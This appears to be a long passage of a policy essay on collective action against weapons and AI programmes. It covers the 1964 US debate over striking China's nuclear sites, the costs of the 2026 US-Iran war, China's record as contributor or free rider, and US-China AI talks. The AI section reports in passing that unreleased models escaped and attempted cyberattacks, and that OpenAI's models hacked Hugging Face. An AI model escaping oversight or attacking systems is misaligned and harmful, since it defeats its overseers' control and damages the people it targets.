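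Taiwan was a frontline state, but it favoured an attack, unlike South Korea in 1994 or the Gulf monarchies in January 2026. Chiang Kai-shek had more to lose from a Chinese bomb than most of China's neighbours did, because it threatened his hopes of returning to the mainland as well as Taiwan's security. Soon after the test, he asked the United States for the means to destroy the Chinese installations, according to a cable summarised in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). He could not have destroyed them without American help.

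Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, compared the options in April 1964. The objections below come from his paper, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, and later summaries of it.

| Option | Main objections |
|---|---|
| American air attack | Many flights needed; high political cost |
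| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan had no significant bomber force; American help would be obvious |
| Sabotage by agents in China | No agents available |
| Airdrop of about 100 Taiwanese commandos | Could damage a site but not destroy it; China might retaliate against Taiwan |

Robert Johnson thought covert action was the most politically feasible option, but doubted that any attack would have a lasting effect. At best, an attack would halt the programme for four or five years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again, probably against better defences. American intelligence might also have missed some sites.

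American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but Baotou had no such reactor. China was instead using uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson described as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" even though it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have left the most important plant running.

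By September 1964, an attack on the factories would probably have come too late to prevent the first test. Chinese workers had assembled a complete nuclear device on 19 August to check the design. A week later, the CIA predicted that China would not test one before 1965.

### How much would a Chinese bomb matter?

In October 1963 Robert Johnson completed a study of what a Chinese bomb would change. According to Burr and Richelson, he concluded that it would not change the relative strength of the major powers or the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. Because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, he thought China would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its own territory was under serious attack. Even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry", according to a passage quoted in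 The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

If he was right, America's strength made an attack less necessary as well as easier. The United States could deter a nuclear China, so it had less to lose from a Chinese bomb (b) than Taiwan did. It also had less drastic ways to limit the harm, such as promising to defend worried allies. American officials had already begun a propaganda campaign to make Asians react to the test with "What took you so long?"

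At a planning lunch on 17 September 1964, Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, argued for an attack. Robert Komer of the White House staff recorded the discussion in a memorandum to Bundy. Rowen thought his colleagues were looking only a few years ahead. He said that Soviet power had grown enormously in the 15 years since the first Soviet bomb test, and that China might have crude intercontinental missiles in another 15 years. He also said that India might build a bomb within a year. Rowen thought that a limited air attack on two sites would delay China by two to five years and that China might prefer to keep quiet about it. Robert Johnson replied that China was much further behind than the Soviet Union had been in 1949 and that a single attack would not be enough.

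Their disagreement about the distant future affected how much a delay was worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike would certainly set China back four years. On a forecast like Rowen's, a nuclear China does 1 unit of harm to the United States in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on up to 15 in the fifteenth. On a forecast like Robert Johnson's, it does 3 units every year. Both forecasts total 15 units over the first five years. But over 15 years, the delay prevents 54 units of harm on the first forecast (the harm of the four worst years) and only 12 on the second.

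If the United States would lose 40 units by striking alone and 10 by striking with Soviet consent, Rowen's forecast justifies striking alone, while Robert Johnson's forecast justifies a strike only with Soviet consent.

Rowen seems to have been right about how far China's weapons would develop, but wrong to fear that they might make China more adventurous. China tested an intercontinental missile in 1980, close to his date, but India did not test a nuclear device until 1974. Burr and Richelson judge that the calmer forecasts proved far more accurate, because the bomb did not lead China to launch an onslaught on its neighbours.

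Governments have to make a similar forecast about a rival's AI project, and may find it harder because they have less experience of what it would let the rival do.

### The decision of September 1964

President Johnson had already decided by the time Rowen spoke. On 15 September Rusk, McCone, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, met at the State Department. They agreed that it would be better to let China test its bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the possibility of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, or of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. The president approved their recommendations the same day. Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb* describes the decision as only "provisionally" ruling out a strike.

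Rusk seems to have already accepted that China would get the bomb. In his *Memorandum for the Record*, McCone (1964) writes that Rusk thought knowing the date of the test would not change policy, because he could think of no political action to take in response.

Ten days later Bundy invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to hold private talks on China's nuclear programme. Dobrynin made clear that the Soviet government already took the Chinese bomb for granted, and gently mentioned that the Soviet treaty with China still existed.

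The hope that another state would act (w) cannot explain the American decision. Khrushchev had refused the year before, and Taiwan could not stop the programme by itself. Under the rule, a state is more willing to act alone when no one else is likely to act, but the United States still held back.

Retaliation clearly mattered, because President Johnson was trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. He was also campaigning for re-election as the candidate of peace. In early October his administration cancelled a spy flight over the Chinese test site, mainly because an incident could have embarrassed it in the month before the vote. Given that caution, he was unlikely to order a bombing raid.

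But the exceptions that President Johnson's advisers made suggest that the value of stopping China decided the matter. If the United States and China were already at war, bombing the nuclear sites would add little political or military risk. In November McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the sites would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. So officials thought that delaying the Chinese bomb was worth something, but not worth starting a war. Robert Johnson's paper had also concluded that the bomb was not significant enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". The low chance of lasting success (q) further weakened the case for an attack.

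Robert Johnson's analysis may not have changed anyone's mind. A condensed version reached the president in May 1964, but the surviving White House copy of the full paper on military action has no marks showing that he read it. The president also wanted to avoid a war with China, so he had good reason to welcome a reassuring forecast. Bundy knew the argument and thought that an earlier summary "defused the issue too much". Even in December, George Rathjens, an arms control official, complained that Robert Johnson had underestimated the danger, arguing that losing its two or three largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

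Kennedy estimated b to be higher and might have decided differently, but he was killed in November 1963, before Robert Johnson had finished comparing the ways to attack. Kennedy had also doubted that the commando raid would work. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked without the Soviet Union.

### Why the superpowers never joined forces

The Soviet Union had reasons to refuse to help the United States attack China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. It claimed to lead the world's communist movement, and helping to attack a communist country would have badly damaged that claim if word got out. China was already looking for signs of such a deal. On 22 July 1963, while Harriman was still in Moscow, China's official news agency accused the Americans of going "all out to woo Soviet co-operation" against the programme, according to a report carried by the New Zealand Press Association.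 The Soviet government also seemed more worried about West Germany getting access to nuclear weapons than about China building them.

The two superpowers' roles had reversed by 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border and Soviet officials asked American officials how the United States would respond to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The United States did not support the idea. Burr and Richelson say it is unclear whether the Soviet Union intended to attack, so the question may have been partly meant to frighten China.

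President Richard Nixon was less worried about a nuclear China than the Soviet leaders were, and thought its growing power was a reason to improve relations rather than attack. By early 1964, some of the State Department's Soviet experts had argued that a small Chinese nuclear force might help to deter the Soviet Union without threatening the United States. On that view, the United States would have been worse off if the Soviet Union had destroyed the Chinese programme, because it would have lost a useful counterweight. But Nixon may have been less firm in his position, as the journalist Patrick Tyler argues that he seriously considered giving a Soviet attack tacit support.

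The United States and the Soviet Union could have formed a k-group of two, since together they had more than enough military power to destroy China's nuclear sites. But both would have had to want an attack at the same time. Kennedy was alarmed when Khrushchev was not, and by the time Soviet leaders became alarmed, Nixon wanted China's friendship. Because they were rivals, each also had reason to leave the other facing a hostile nuclear China. By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, so an attack would have been much more dangerous than when Kennedy first suggested one.

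## The 2026 war with Iran and American willingness to pay

In 1964 American officials decided that delaying a Chinese bomb was not worth a war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the American government gave preventing an Iranian bomb as one of its reasons. The war has lasted long enough for American voters to notice its costs, so it is some evidence of how long they would pay to stop a rival's AI project.

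### From the first strikes to the talks of late 2026

The American government also said it wanted to change Iran's regime and to respond to the killing of thousands of Iranian protesters. The first attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. According to Michigan Public's *The Iran war now has a price tag ($25 billion)* (2026), the Pentagon says it hit about 13,000 targets before President Trump declared a ceasefire on 7 April.

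Iran attacked American bases and America's Arab allies, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz. This caused the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. After talks in Islamabad failed in April, the United States blockaded Iranian shipping. Reopening the strait, which had been open before the war, then became one of its main goals. Some of the later American spending therefore went on undoing Iran's retaliation rather than stopping its nuclear programme.

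In mid-June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that the United States would waive its sanctions but not end them permanently. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that on 1 July negotiators returned to shipping questions supposedly settled two weeks earlier and made no progress on nuclear issues. Iran planned to charge ships tolls from mid-August.

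The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. The United States resumed its attacks to end Iranian control there, according to AFP's *Iran says progress in Oman talks on Strait of Hormuz management* (2026). By August it seemed ready to give up that aim. Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) reported that the administration might let Iran and Oman manage the strait, hoping that Iran would eventually make concessions on its nuclear programme.

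In September negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Indirect talks continued in November. But on 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country's leader had not authorised talks, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

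### Iran's uranium after nine months

Eslami also said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium as highly enriched as Iran's, but the agency has been unable to verify the stockpile since June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the only site inspectors have visited since then is the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026. The plant's reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5 per cent.

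Iran told the agency in November that it would not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme. But it said it had a "firm commitment" to resume full cooperation once conditions allowed.

International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reports that an Iranian lawmaker, Esmail Kowsari, said the 2025 strikes destroyed buildings above ground but damaged neither the centrifuges nor the 60 per cent enriched uranium. Satellite evidence makes the claim about the centrifuges hard to believe, and Iranian politicians have reason to play down the damage. The claim about the uranium is harder to dismiss, because nobody outside Iran can check it. The article also reports that Iran's foreign ministry rules out sending the uranium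 abroad. Iran could still dilute it at home, which was the minimum in the June memorandum.

### The American bill

Two months into the war, Defense News (2026) reported the first official estimate of the war's cost, $25 billion, most of it for munitions. By then the war had killed 13 American service members and wounded 400.

| Date in 2026 | Official estimate of military cost |
|---|---|
| 29 April | $25 billion |
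| 12 May | $29 billion |
| July | $37.5 billion |
| 28 October | more than $47 billion |
| 13 November | $48.3 billion |

These totals are probably too low. ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026) notes that even the latest total leaves out damage to American bases. By one estimate, an Iranian attack on the US Navy's regional headquarters in Bahrain did at least $400 million of damage. The acting navy secretary said he could not give a full assessment because the area was still too dangerous to visit.

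Other estimates from the spring already roughly matched or exceeded the Pentagon's November total. In CBS News' *Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion*, officials familiar with internal assessments attributed much of the gap to replacing lost equipment, including 24 Reaper drones that can cost $30 million or more each. Responsible Statecraft's *Expert* gives journalist Stephen Semler's independent estimate of $71.8 billion for the first 60 days, which includes $11.9 billion in lost or damaged equipment and American subsidies for Israel's bombs and interceptors.

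Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, put the war's total cost to American taxpayers and consumers at $132 billion or more by June, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $1,000 per household. Even if military spending had reached $50 billion by then, it would have been less than two-fifths of this total. Americans must have borne the rest in other ways, such as higher fuel prices.

The war's military cost of $48.3 billion is only about 3 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the administration has requested from Congress. The blockade costs about $32.5 million a day, or $12 billion a year. Americans have paid for a large military for decades without much protest, so if the war's cost turned them against it, the price of fuel is a more likely reason than military spending.

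### Which allies helped

Israel was the only state that attacked alongside the United States from the first day. If Semler is right to include the subsidies, the United States also paid for some of the munitions Israel used. Israel had more to fear from an Iranian bomb, but the richer United States covered part of its costs, as Olson would have expected.

Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board in March that they had not taken part in the strikes. In the E3's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026), they offered only to defend their own interests and their regional allies. During the summer ceasefire, European countries offered to help clear mines from the strait, but Iran resisted. Clearing mines after a ceasefire carries much less risk of retaliation than bombing does, and it would have brought European consumers cheaper oil.

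Europeans also paid higher energy prices because of a war they had not chosen, so they were not simply free-riding. Some of the Gulf monarchies, which had opposed the war, fought after Iran attacked them.

### The November midterms

President Trump was unusually open about ignoring the war's cost. "I don't think about Americans' financial situation," he said in May, adding that he thought only about keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. When asked in Congress about the cost, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied, "What is it worth to ensure that Iran never gets a nuclear weapon?"

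Hegseth's question assumes that the war ensures this, meaning that q is 1. If an Iranian bomb would do $1 trillion of harm to the United States (an invented figure), a war that cost Americans $132 billion would have to lower the chance of a bomb by more than 13 percentage points to be worth it. Nobody can say whether the war has done so while the uranium is unaccounted for.

Congress has not stopped the war. Members of both parties helped block a war powers resolution, the main tool lawmakers have for ending a war they have not authorised. But on 3 November the Republicans lost control of Congress. The unpopular war and its economic effects contributed to their losses, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

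That is plausible, but it is a journalist's judgement, not a measurement. The president's party loses seats in most midterm elections, even in peacetime. Voters may also have punished the Republicans for high prices without having a view on Iran's nuclear programme. To isolate the war's effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who differed in their exposure to it, for example in how much they drove.

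Trump's behaviour after the election suggests that he took the result seriously. On 8 November he gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). But the election cannot be the only reason for the diplomacy. AFP's *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026) appeared on the morning of election day, before anyone knew the result. Trump had also resumed bombing Iran in July, less than four months before the midterms.

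Trump cannot run for president again, so other Republicans suffered most of the electoral damage. A president hoping for a second term might have ended the war sooner or not started it.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and can restrict funding for the war, because the administration still needs lawmakers to approve its defence budget. A war that voters disliked in November may therefore become harder to fund a few months later, even under the same president.

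### How an election weakens a long campaign

A state has less reason to start a pressure campaign if it expects to lose patience before the campaign succeeds. Suppose that stopping a programme takes 18 months of pressure at a cost of 5 units a month, or 90 in all, and that success is worth 120, so the campaign is worthwhile. Now suppose that an election falls after nine months, and there is an even chance that the winners will end the campaign with nothing achieved. The expected benefit drops to 60, which is less than the expected cost of 67.5, so the state should not start. The expected cost is 67.5 because the state always bears the cost of the first nine months and has an even chance of bearing the cost of the rest.

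The target can make the same calculation. If Iran expected American voters to tire of the war, it had reason to hold out until November. A few days after the Republican defeat, Iran refused to send its uranium abroad, which fits this account.

Other evidence does not fit so well. Around the same time, reports suggested that Iran was willing to discuss more nuclear issues than before and had dropped its demand to control the strait. The blockade was hurting Iran too. The side that holds out longer wins, and a government that does not face competitive elections can still give up because it runs out of money.

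### Disliking this war and disliking enforcement

Americans could dislike the war with Iran and still be willing to pay for a different one, because the purpose of this war was unusually open to dispute. At a hearing in April, Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat, pointed out that the administration had called an Iranian nuclear weapon an imminent threat in February, after claiming that the strikes of June 2025 had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. Hegseth replied that Iran "had not given up their nuclear ambitions".

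Both statements could be true, since a country can lose its factories and keep its aims. But a government that exaggerates its first success will find it harder to ask for money for a second attempt. This would matter for AI, because strikes or sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. A president who announced that strikes had ended a rival's AI project might have to justify bombing it again a year later.

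The war also had several aims besides the nuclear one. A voter might have supported strikes on enrichment plants but not the killing of Iran's leader, or supported both until petrol became too expensive. Another might oppose any attack that Congress had not approved. An ordinary approval question records the same answer for all of them. To measure willingness to pay for enforcement, a poll would have to describe several possible operations and vary the price, the chance of success and the number of allies separately.

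Other American policies suggest that voters will tolerate some enforcement costs. The chip controls on China have lasted since 2022 under presidents of both parties, and chipmakers have pushed hardest to loosen them. Lost Nvidia sales do not raise household bills. The sabotage at Natanz was secret, so voters could not object to it at the time.

These cases suggest that how a cost reaches voters matters as well as its size. This puts an enforcer at a disadvantage, because the target has some control over how voters are affected. Iran could not defeat the American air force, but it could make Americans pay more for fuel by closing the Strait of Hormuz. China could try something similar by restricting rare earth exports. A rival whose data centres were under attack would have a strong reason to look for retaliation that the attacker's voters would feel.

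### The politics of slowing AI

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Unreleased models had recently escaped and attempted cyberattacks, but these incidents did not settle whether the danger was real. On 14 September, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax".

The president's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

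Trump's view of the danger seems to have changed more than his view of what to do about it. His government tightened the chip controls on China the same day he rejected robust regulation. Both choices favour the American lead, which a slowdown at home would put at risk.

The company leaders may also not have been the best people to persuade the public. Although they know more about their own models than almost anyone else, a slowdown could protect leading companies from newer competitors, so a sceptical voter could discount their warnings. Trump gave his supporters a reason to do so when he used the word "hoax".

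Support for slowing AI at home would not necessarily mean support for stopping a rival. A voter might want American companies to slow down because of lost jobs or electricity prices, but not want a confrontation with China over its data centres. Another might fear only Chinese AI. A treaty that slowed both countries could appeal to both voters, but if China broke it, the United States would have to decide again whether to accept the burden of enforcement.

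### An immediate cost for a disputed danger

The disagreement about AI matters most when enforcement is expensive. Suppose a rival's success would cost each American household $50,000, and enforcement has an even chance of preventing it but costs each household $1,000. It makes sense for a voter to support enforcement if they think the rival has more than a 4 per cent chance of succeeding without it. A voter who puts that chance at 10 per cent expects to gain $1,500 on average and should be willing to pay, but one who puts it at 2 per cent expects to lose $500.

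If enforcement costs $200, the threshold falls to 0.8 per cent, so both should support it. A cheap policy can survive an election even if voters disagree about AI. They would have to agree much more closely to accept a shock like the one in 2026. A voter who thinks the danger is a hoax would reject even the cheap policy.

A conflict with China could cause a much larger shock. Iran's economy is tiny next to China's, yet its retaliation helped cost Americans about $1,000 per household in four months. But people who believed that a rival was about to build superintelligence might accept far more hardship than they would over Iran, since few Americans thought an Iranian bomb would threaten their country's survival.

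Successful enforcement would also make the danger harder to see. If controls or sabotage kept a rival from finishing its project, voters would see the higher prices but have no disaster to compare them with. An opposition candidate could say there had never been a threat. The government's best evidence would probably be secret intelligence, and after Iraq in 2003 many voters would distrust it.

An expensive campaign would therefore be more likely to survive politically if it was short and began soon after an election, or if leaders of both parties had committed to it before voters felt the costs. Sabotage and export controls might last longer than open war, at least until the rival found a way to retaliate that hurt voters.

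## China's record: contributor or free rider?

China had more oil at stake in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 than the United States or Israel, but it left the fighting to them. American presidents have complained about Chinese free riding for years. In 2014 Barack Obama told the *New York Times* that the Chinese had been "free riders for the last 30 years". Two weeks later, on a visit to Mongolia, Xi Jinping replied that China's neighbours were welcome to hitch a ride on its development.

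### The Kindleberger trap

The American political scientist Joseph Nye named this worry in a 2017 essay, *The Kindleberger Trap*. Kindleberger had blamed the disasters of the 1930s on a gap in leadership, when Britain could no longer supply global public goods and the United States, which had overtaken it, would not. Nye feared that China might leave a similar gap. His concern was that China would do too little, whereas the better-known "Thucydides trap" concerns a China so strong that the established power's fear of it leads to war. He thought China's record at the time was mixed.

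Chinese officials usually answer the charge of free-riding in two ways. First, they say China rejects coercion, including sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. On this view, if an embargo or an air strike does harm, no country can free-ride on it. Second, they say nobody consulted China. In 2011 China abstained, which let the Security Council authorise force to protect civilians in Libya, but it protested when NATO's bombing helped to overthrow the government.

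These replies can be checked against what China does. If they are sincere, China should pay its share of actions approved by the Security Council, where it has a veto, and should not coerce other countries for its own purposes.

### Pirates and peacekeepers

In December 2008 China sent two destroyers and a supply ship to the Gulf of Aden, where Somali pirates were hijacking merchant ships travelling to and from the Suez Canal. The Security Council had authorised action against the pirates and Somalia's government had agreed to it, so China had no reason to object. According to its 2019 defence white paper, China sent 31 task groups with 26,000 personnel in the first ten years, and they protected more than 6,600 ships. An earlier white paper says 49 per cent of the ships escorted by the end of 2012 were foreign.

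China also had its own ships to protect. About 1,265 passed through the gulf in the first eleven months of 2008, and officials said a fifth had come under attack. The patrols also gave China's navy, which had little experience in distant waters, a reason to practise there. Recorded Somali attacks fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, and NATO ended its mission in 2016, but China kept sending ships and in 2017 opened its first overseas military base nearby, in Djibouti. Private gain (g in the decision rule) may therefore be a better explanation than piracy for why China stayed. Retaliation (r) was close to zero because pirates can do little to China.

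China's contribution to UN peacekeeping is larger and harder to explain by self-interest. It had about 1,800 peacekeepers in the field in 2025, more than the other four permanent members of the Security Council combined, although Nepal and Rwanda each sent several times as many. For 2025 to 2027 it owes nearly 24 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, compared with about 26 per cent for the United States. China's share of a $5.4 billion budget is roughly $1.3 billion a year.

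But the UN sets these shares by a formula based mainly on national income, with a surcharge for permanent members, so China's dues have risen mostly because of its economic growth rather than a decision to be generous. NATO's common funds work similarly. China has tended to pay late in the year, though the United States owes far more. The sum is also small for China, at less than 0.01 per cent of its GDP.

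Troops are a better test, because China can choose whether to send them. Its first full infantry battalion, about 700 soldiers, went to South Sudan in 2015. China's state oil company held about 40 per cent of the main oil venture there, and the Security Council's mandate for the mission included protecting civilians at oil installations. The battalion also protected South Sudanese who had no connection with oil. Two of its soldiers died when fighting reached the capital in July 2016. A UN investigation found that the battalion had abandoned some of its defensive positions at least twice during the fighting, but other contingents also performed badly.

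### Sanctions on North Korea

The sanctions on North Korea are the closest parallel in China's record to stopping a rival AI project. China voted for every round of Security Council sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme from 2006 to 2017. More than nine-tenths of North Korea's trade is with China, so the sanctions could do little unless China enforced them.

For a time China seriously enforced the sanctions on North Korea. Its recorded imports from the country fell by 88 per cent in 2018, to about $210 million. But UN experts later estimated that North Korea exported $370 million worth of coal in the first eight months of 2019, despite a complete ban, and that most of it moved by ship-to-ship transfer onto Chinese barges. Those coal exports were worth more than all of China's recorded imports from North Korea in 2018. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed a further round of sanctions.

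A North Korea without nuclear weapons would benefit South Korea, Japan and the United States as well as China. But if sanctions brought down the North Korean government, China alone would have millions of potential refugees on its border, and possibly American troops there after a Korean reunification. China therefore wanted enough pressure to restrain the nuclear programme but not enough to cause a collapse. In 2017 it resisted an American proposal to cut off North Korea's oil entirely, and the Security Council limited the supply instead.

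China enforced the sanctions on North Korea patchily, even though it had been consulted on them and had voted for them when it could have used its veto. Its claim to reject coercion looks like a weak excuse, because it was putting economic pressure on South Korea at the same time. After South Korea let the United States install a missile defence system whose radar could reach into China, China stopped group tours and put pressure on the Korean company that had provided the land. Chinese visits to South Korea fell by almost half in 2017. China used economic pressure more openly against the country defending itself from North Korean missiles than against North Korea.

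### Shipping in the Red Sea and at Hormuz

When the Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, the United States and the European Union each organised naval missions to protect shipping. China joined neither, although its warships were already patrolling nearby, and it abstained in January 2024 when the Security Council voted to condemn the attacks. By April 2024 the US Navy had fired nearly $1 billion worth of munitions.

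China had found an easier way to protect its ships. The Houthis said they would not attack them, and some vessels began broadcasting that they had Chinese owners or crews. The promise was not completely reliable, since a Houthi missile hit a Chinese-owned tanker in March 2024. But it gave China a private substitute for the public good, which lowered b, China's loss if the attacks continued. A target can break up a coalition this way, by exempting the members that care least about the others.

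China did make an effort that would have benefited other countries. Iranian sources told Reuters that Chinese officials had asked Iran to restrain the Houthis or risk harm to its business with China. The Houthi attacks continued, so either China did not press very hard or Iran had less control over the Houthis than outsiders assumed.

The reply that nobody consulted China is much stronger in the case of Hormuz. If China's navy had helped to reopen the strait, it would have been repairing damage from an American and Israeli war that China had opposed. It would also have been working against Iran, a partner that sold most of its exported oil to China.

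China's public contribution was diplomatic. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results from Xi's visit to Washington in September, includes an agreement that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and that no country may charge tolls on international waterways. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the American statement also included both points. The agreement on tolls had substance because Iran had plans to charge them and China is Iran's biggest customer.

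Free passage benefits every country that ships goods through the strait, but China would save the most. Before the war, it received roughly 5 million barrels of oil a day that way. A hypothetical toll of one dollar a barrel would have cost it about $1.8 billion a year if the importers had paid it.

The statement did not commit China to send ships, contribute money or buy less Iranian oil. By November, even statements like it had become harder to find. President Trump said at his meeting with Xi in Shenzhen that the two had a mutual interest in energy flowing through the strait, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that Beijing's account of the same meeting did not name Iran.

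### An AI organisation and a draft export list

China has offered the world more on AI than it did on shipping, but it has mostly offered access to the technology rather than protection from it. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, counts 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes China's pitch to developing countries as a chance to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

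Poorer countries may well gain from this, and China gains users for its models and allies against American chip controls. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". An organisation whose members hold that view is unlikely to help stop an AI project by cutting off its supplies.

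China's open models, which anyone can download and run, have both benefits and dangers for the public. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models hacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them in its defence. The team used an open Chinese model instead. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says attackers are using them. Both men could easily be right, because a model that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders and attackers alike.

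On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. If the controls kept dangerous systems from criminals, other countries would benefit too.

The details suggest that this benefit would be small. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. A foreign criminal could therefore still use a Chinese model online or download an older one, while a foreign company would find it harder to build on China's best unpublished methods. Like the American chip controls, the draft looks like a joint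 product that mainly serves national advantage. It would also not slow AI development inside China. The final list may differ, but until it takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the US proposed the alert system there and that chip controls were not on the agenda, although Xi badly wanted them loosened. Within a week, the two leaders had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

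In November, after the Shenzhen meeting, American officials announced two further agreements. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Beijing's account, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither agreement.

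| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | Agreed, on "super intelligence" | Agreed, on "AI" | What it should produce |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | What counts as an incident, and who staffs the channel |
| Minimum guardrails (November) | Agreed, according to Trump | Not mentioned; Xi called for more coordination on safety risks | What "minimum" means |
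| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned; Xi said AI must stay under human control | How it would work |

Both governments published the September agreements in nearly the same words, so the terms are well established, though the two versions name the technology differently. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that says both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's list says "AI" throughout. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That goes further than China's list, which promises only to exchange views and set up the incident channel.

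The November claims are weaker. Trump admitted that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of minimum guardrails. In one interview, Bessent first said the military agreement covered "any military decisions", then said it covered only the launch of a major operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but might be allowed under the second. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments said so.

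China's silence does not prove that there was no agreement, because Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting also left out the trade truce, which certainly exists. Xi may have nodded at a general remark that Trump then reported as a deal, or he may have agreed to a deal but not wanted to be held to it.

Neither government has announced a limit on how capable a model may become, or any inspections or penalties. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China and the United States have therefore both given up very little so far.

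Using the incident channel could harm a country that has something embarrassing to report, though. Suppose an alert would save the other country 30 units of harm, but the sender would lose 10 units in secrets and prestige. If both are equally likely to have the next accident, each expects to gain from a rule that both always report. But the country that has just had the accident would rather keep quiet, unless it thinks the other will withhold a later warning in response. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not cover what would happen after an alert. Whether China reports the first serious accident in one of its laboratories will be better evidence of its willingness to accept such losses than the summits have been.

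### If the project to be stopped were American

China has more reason than most states to fear an American breakthrough, since it is the rival the United States most wants to stay ahead of. It also could not expect much help in stopping one, because most rich countries are American allies. In the decision rule, b is therefore large and w is low, and both favour acting.

China has also accepted heavy losses before when it felt threatened. In October 1950, a year after the Communists took power, it entered the Korean War against the United States, which was much richer and had nuclear weapons, because American-led forces were approaching the Chinese border. By its own official count, China lost more than 197,000 people. Its successful use of rare earth restrictions in 2025 shows that it will use economic coercion against a peer.

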